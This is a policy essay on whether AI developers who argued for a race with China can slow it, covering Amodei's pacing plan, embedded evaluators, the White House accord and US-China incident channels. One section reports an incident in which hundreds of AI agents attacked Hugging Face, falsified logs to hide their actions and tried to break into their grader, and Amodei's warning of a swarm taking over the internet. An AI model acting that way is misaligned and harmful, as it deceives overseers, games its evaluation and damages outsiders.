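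The framing may have had its largest effect on bills that nobody introduced. A senator who expects to be accused of helping China may never draft a licensing bill, and her decision leaves no record. The lack of a comprehensive federal AI law is weak evidence of this effect, because Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general data privacy law, and for most of that time nobody was talking about an AI race with China.

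## Can those who argued for the race slow it down?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, after arguing for years that a careful company must stay at the frontier. The next three months were a test of whether someone who believes in the race can also slow it down.

### A summer of accidents

The most immediate reason was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the policy writer Aditya Sinha adds that the agents sacrificed copies of themselves for the group and tried to break into the program grading them.

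The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two other accidents: a May incident involving the public software library RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident, and it hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one.

Amodei admitted that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and said every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The timeframe is his judgement, and he offers no calculation for it.

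Many of the industry's staff were worried too. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. In the passage that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes, they ask for government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. The request is modest, but developing the tools first makes sense, because a company can't convince its rivals that it has slowed down until someone has worked out how to check. Singer says the science of checking is still young.

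OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks in August, and in late September, after more incidents, it paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported. These pauses count against the strongest version of the race argument, that a company can't risk stopping for anything. But they were short and followed accidents that had embarrassed the company. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report whose title means "Fear of losing control", notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing frontier models during the autumn and said they wanted to moderate the pace, not halt it.

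### How much a lead can buy

Amodei's September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sinha describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

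He also set a limit on the second step. According to Bauschard's summary, democracies can slow down by no more than American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead.

Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by seven months, which is Epoch AI's average, and that Chinese developers continue at full speed. If American developers work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so China catches up after 14 months. In that time they make seven months of progress, which leaves seven months for safety work, the same length as their original lead. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 28 months, and they would still gain seven months for safety work.

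Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In November he estimated that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so it would cover one year of that at most. This explains why he asks the United States both to slow down and to hold China back. The two requests are consistent, though Sinha calls the combination an unresolved tension. The more slowly China moves, the longer the United States can slow down before China catches up.

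If China's leaders apply the same rule, they can't slow down at all, because their companies are behind. If the Americans then use up their lead, the two countries will be level and the rule won't allow either to slow down, just when their models are more capable than ever. So if both governments follow the rule, they gain extra time only once, and no more than the length of the American lead. Amodei warned about this kind of close race in his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk.

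American companies could slow down without an agreement if Chinese companies stay close partly by copying American models. The Chinese companies would then slow down too, and the American lead would last longer than calculated. thezvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests for a similar reason, which is that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward.

### Lead in what, and for how long?

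A rule that depends on the size of a lead also needs somebody to measure that lead. Bauschard asks what the leader would be ahead in, which matters because one country may lead in chatbots and another in robotics. He also asks how long a lead would last. An American company could release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October, and the permitted slowdown would then end within a month.

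Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't abandon AI while China continues, and he thinks it needs drones and cyber defences that can match China's. But his argument suggests that it would be better to base a rule for pacing on particular abilities than on a general lead. Developers could, for example, agree to slow down unless China was about to gain a cyberweapon that American defenders couldn't detect. Officials would still need good intelligence, but they would at least know what to look for.

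He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that Beijing could control AI and use it to dominate democracies. The contradiction is weaker than Bauschard suggests, because nobody knows whether developers will keep control, and it is reasonable to fear both outcomes. Still, the less likely anyone is to control the most powerful systems, the less it matters which country builds them, and Amodei doesn't say how he weighs one fear against the other.

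Sinha applies a model of a two-player race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to the same problem. Its four inputs are the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these, both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

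Sinha thinks Amodei is worried about the last of these, which the researchers call Subversion. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't end it. Yet by Sinha's count, Amodei writes three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing accident data with Beijing. A model with four inputs can't settle chip policy, because a real laggard with too few chips may be unable to sprint. But it suggests that sharing records of what went wrong at Hugging Face with Beijing could be more useful than keeping them in an American company's files.

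### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's proposal within two days. Altman went furthest, saying that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right." But Sinha points out that none of them named a rate at which AI should improve, so their support required no sacrifice. He also reports that a proposal for the industry to regulate itself had failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company called the president and complained that it would entrench the three leading developers.

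Donald Trump rejected the idea at once. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he called the fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman answered indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". A leader who believes that would accept almost any risk of an accident rather than slow down first. In the KU Leuven model, a larger prize for the winner leaves less room for an agreement that both sides would rationally accept.

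Companies could in theory slow down without the president. David Sacks objected that the two leading developers needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that the threat of lawsuits already gives them a reason to make their AI behave. Two chief executives added that customers abandon agents that misbehave. Sinha answers that the swarm attacked outsiders, whose interests no customer was paying to protect, and that courts can award damages only after the harm is done. Sinha is right about the swarm, but Sacks has a point about permission, because OpenAI had just paused without asking for it.

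A joint slowdown is legally harder than a pause by one company, because competitors who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support, and by November lawyers were publishing advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Leicht reports an argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. If that is right, a hostile government could block a joint slowdown without passing a new law.

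Leicht adds that the industry hasn't decided what a proper pace would be. Companies might limit the abilities of new models, the computing power they spend on training, or the share of their resources they put into new models. They would then have to check one another's compliance. Some frontier developers haven't joined, and he thinks that if even one major developer defects, the world faces almost as much risk as before. His view may be a little pessimistic about accidents in general, since one careless company probably causes fewer than five would, but it is right about a danger that only has to happen once.

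### How the plan looked from Beijing

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", the phrase Biden's officials had used.

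Chinese commentators focused on these demands. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. China's foreign ministry called the talk of danger fearmongering.

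The charge of containment is accurate about part of the plan, since Amodei says openly that he wants to keep China behind. That doesn't mean safety is a pretext, because a company that wanted only to contain China would have asked for the chip controls and left out the limits on itself. But a Chinese official who reads the essay sees that Chinese developers are already limited while American ones only might be, so he has little reason to treat the offer as a joint safety project.

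*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times by a freelance policy adviser, makes a related complaint about tone. The adviser thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He or she cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, but admits that the research was about voters, not leaders. Leaders have made deals with enemies they regularly insulted, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, so the terms offered to China probably matter more than the words used to describe it.

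Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a deal that paces both countries. This differs from holding China back indefinitely, because a threat works only if the country making it is willing to withdraw it. China can also threaten the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Beijing now has sharper ways to retaliate, such as limiting rare earth exports, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

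Singer thinks Beijing's refusal reflects current politics and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, the best time for an agreement is after they see those signs, and the Americans would need to still have some of their lead by then.

### Who checks the company?

Only the first of Amodei's three steps has been tried. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that this step relies on trusting the industry to regulate itself. He believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic listed its shares in November.

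Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic can send away an evaluator it has invited. He also questions who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for one, and those who earn as much will depend on the company they inspect. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed.

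Sinha adds that Anthropic would keep a "narrow" power to redact what the evaluators publish. He also cites Sacks's complaint that METR, the research group Amodei suggested for the job, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. By December, thezvi had concluded that the companies were doing something useful by letting evaluators in but were withholding some of the access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

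These are good reasons not to rely on the evaluators alone, but weaker reasons to do without them. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is one of the main sources on what the agents did, and outsiders would know less if OpenAI had kept METR out. An evaluator that a company can dismiss may still object publicly when it leaves, which is some protection until a law gives evaluators more.

Karpf also accuses Amodei of supporting only the rules that give Anthropic an advantage. Sinha sees a weakness in this account, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company can rarely shape rules in its favor while the government is punishing it.

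### An accord and a hotline

Two weeks after refusing to slow down, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, can't be enforced in court and doesn't limit how fast anyone builds AI. Trump, who believes that whoever wins AI wins, was evidently willing to accept inspection as long as it didn't slow American companies down.

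Xi Jinping had ended a visit to Washington four days before the signing. He and Trump had agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Bessent said then that he particularly wanted to keep the models away from "non-state actors", TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China was less keen on Trump's preferred name, and its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

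Most of the arrangements the channel needs are not yet in place. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how bad an accident must be before one tells the other. The RubyGems case shows that the first condition isn't yet met even for a company under European rules. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

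A hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, so neither has to trust the other much to use it. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But a country may keep quiet about an accident that would reveal a secret project. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. It is unclear whether the November round achieved anything.

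### Anthropic slows down a little

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, after voters had given Democrats control of the next Congress. He wanted that Congress to pass a law based on five principles. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic says it already does.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers before training or using a powerful model | Publishes risk reports | A company can write a report that satisfies the law and little else |
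| Testing and audits | Pass approved tests, which could block a model | Tests its models and lets outsiders test them | No outsider can yet block a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like an employee's | Has begun working with them | The access falls short of the promise |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Waits 14 days, with safety work exempt | The wait is much shorter than the one he wants for everyone |
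| Pacing | Meet safety standards before building or releasing more capable models | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic decides when the model is ready |

The newest idea, a speed limit, is meant for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Each new model would have to wait a set time before helping to build the next one. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most four rounds a year, however quickly the models worked. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds and a 14-day wait 26. While new models take months to build, the rule would cause only a moderate delay. Its purpose is to stop the rounds from shrinking to weeks or days.

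Compliance would be hard to check from a distance. Amodei's September essay used the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a precedent for a speed limit. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles but can't tell whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company could tell, so an American law that embedded them there could work. But a treaty with China would need each country to let foreigners into its most secret laboratories, or a technical way to check compliance that nobody has built.

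Anthropic's six-week delay is its clearest sacrifice. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), no accident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, although it had released two earlier that month.

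Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, by 5% according to the Bulgarian account and by about 9% according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. The rise may mean that customers reward caution, as the race-to-the-top argument predicts, or that investors thought the delay too short to matter.

Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, though Hassabis had supported pacing in September. He may still have kept his word, because pacing never required companies to stop releasing models, and nobody outside Google knows how its training schedule changed. But the releases show how little an endorsement commits a company to. If Google keeps its old pace, Anthropic's delay makes its own next model safer but not Google's.

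That is the best argument for a law, and Amodei now makes it more plainly than before. He wants federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. That makes it harder than it was in September to accuse him of wanting only rules that suit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, still thinks the large developers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and asks who would restrain the officials with the power to stop a model. A law could exempt small companies, as California's does, but his question about the officials is harder to answer.

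Others think the plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, a pause would delay AI's benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone, even China. Such a pause would remove his first reason, and he would have to rely on the other two. His critics most doubt his confidence in safety, and thezvi finds no explanation for it in the essay.

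### Would another framing help?

Critics of the race framing have suggested several alternatives. Each would change what governments ask of one another, but a government that fears others will cheat will want to know what happens if they do.

Verity Harding, the former DeepMind policy chief, sees the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a model for AI. Under a similar agreement, rivals would ban a few uses of AI that they all fear and keep competing over the rest. The space treaty has no inspectors in orbit, and a country can leave it with a year's notice. During the 1960s the Soviet Union developed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and American officials decided that this didn't break the treaty. The treaty has lasted partly because bombs in orbit offered little that ordinary missiles didn't. Governments want faster AI much more than they wanted orbital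 bombs, so the treaty is a better model for banning particular weapons than for slowing development.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It allowed underground tests because they were harder to detect. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes a similarly narrow agreement, which would require companies selling made-to-order DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers. A terrorist could get around the screening by ordering from a single lax supplier, but inspectors could find that supplier by ordering a forbidden sequence themselves and seeing whether it arrived. The agreement would require almost nothing of AI developers, which makes it achievable but also means that it wouldn't slow them down.

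In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill Bishop suggests a permanent forum where the two countries would discuss dangers that neither can handle alone, such as AI-assisted plagues and accidents with nuclear weapons. They would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, and do some joint research. Bishop drafted the proposal with OpenAI's Astra model because he thinks AI should have a say. He doubts that the politics will allow such a forum. If one side stopped cooperating, the other would lose some meetings and some shared data, so the forum would be easy to join but would give neither country much reason to stay.

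A single international laboratory for the most powerful AI would change the race, because no country could win it alone. The nearest precedent is the United States' 1946 offer to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority with the power to inspect and punish. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused to accept inspection while the United States kept its lead. Amodei's plan gives China a similar reason to refuse.

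Agreements to share the benefits of AI instead make losing the race less frightening. A government that is sure of receiving the cures and some of the wealth has less reason to cut corners on safety. Lower enmity has the same effect in models of the race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 includes a similar bargain: countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power and accept inspections. Most have kept to it, but North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

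The country that wins the AI race may be the one most tempted to break a promise to share, because once it has a decisive advantage, nobody can force it to share anything. Its promise would be more believable if it started sharing earlier, while other countries could still retaliate. But the first thing China would ask for is advanced chips, and Amodei wants Washington to withhold them.
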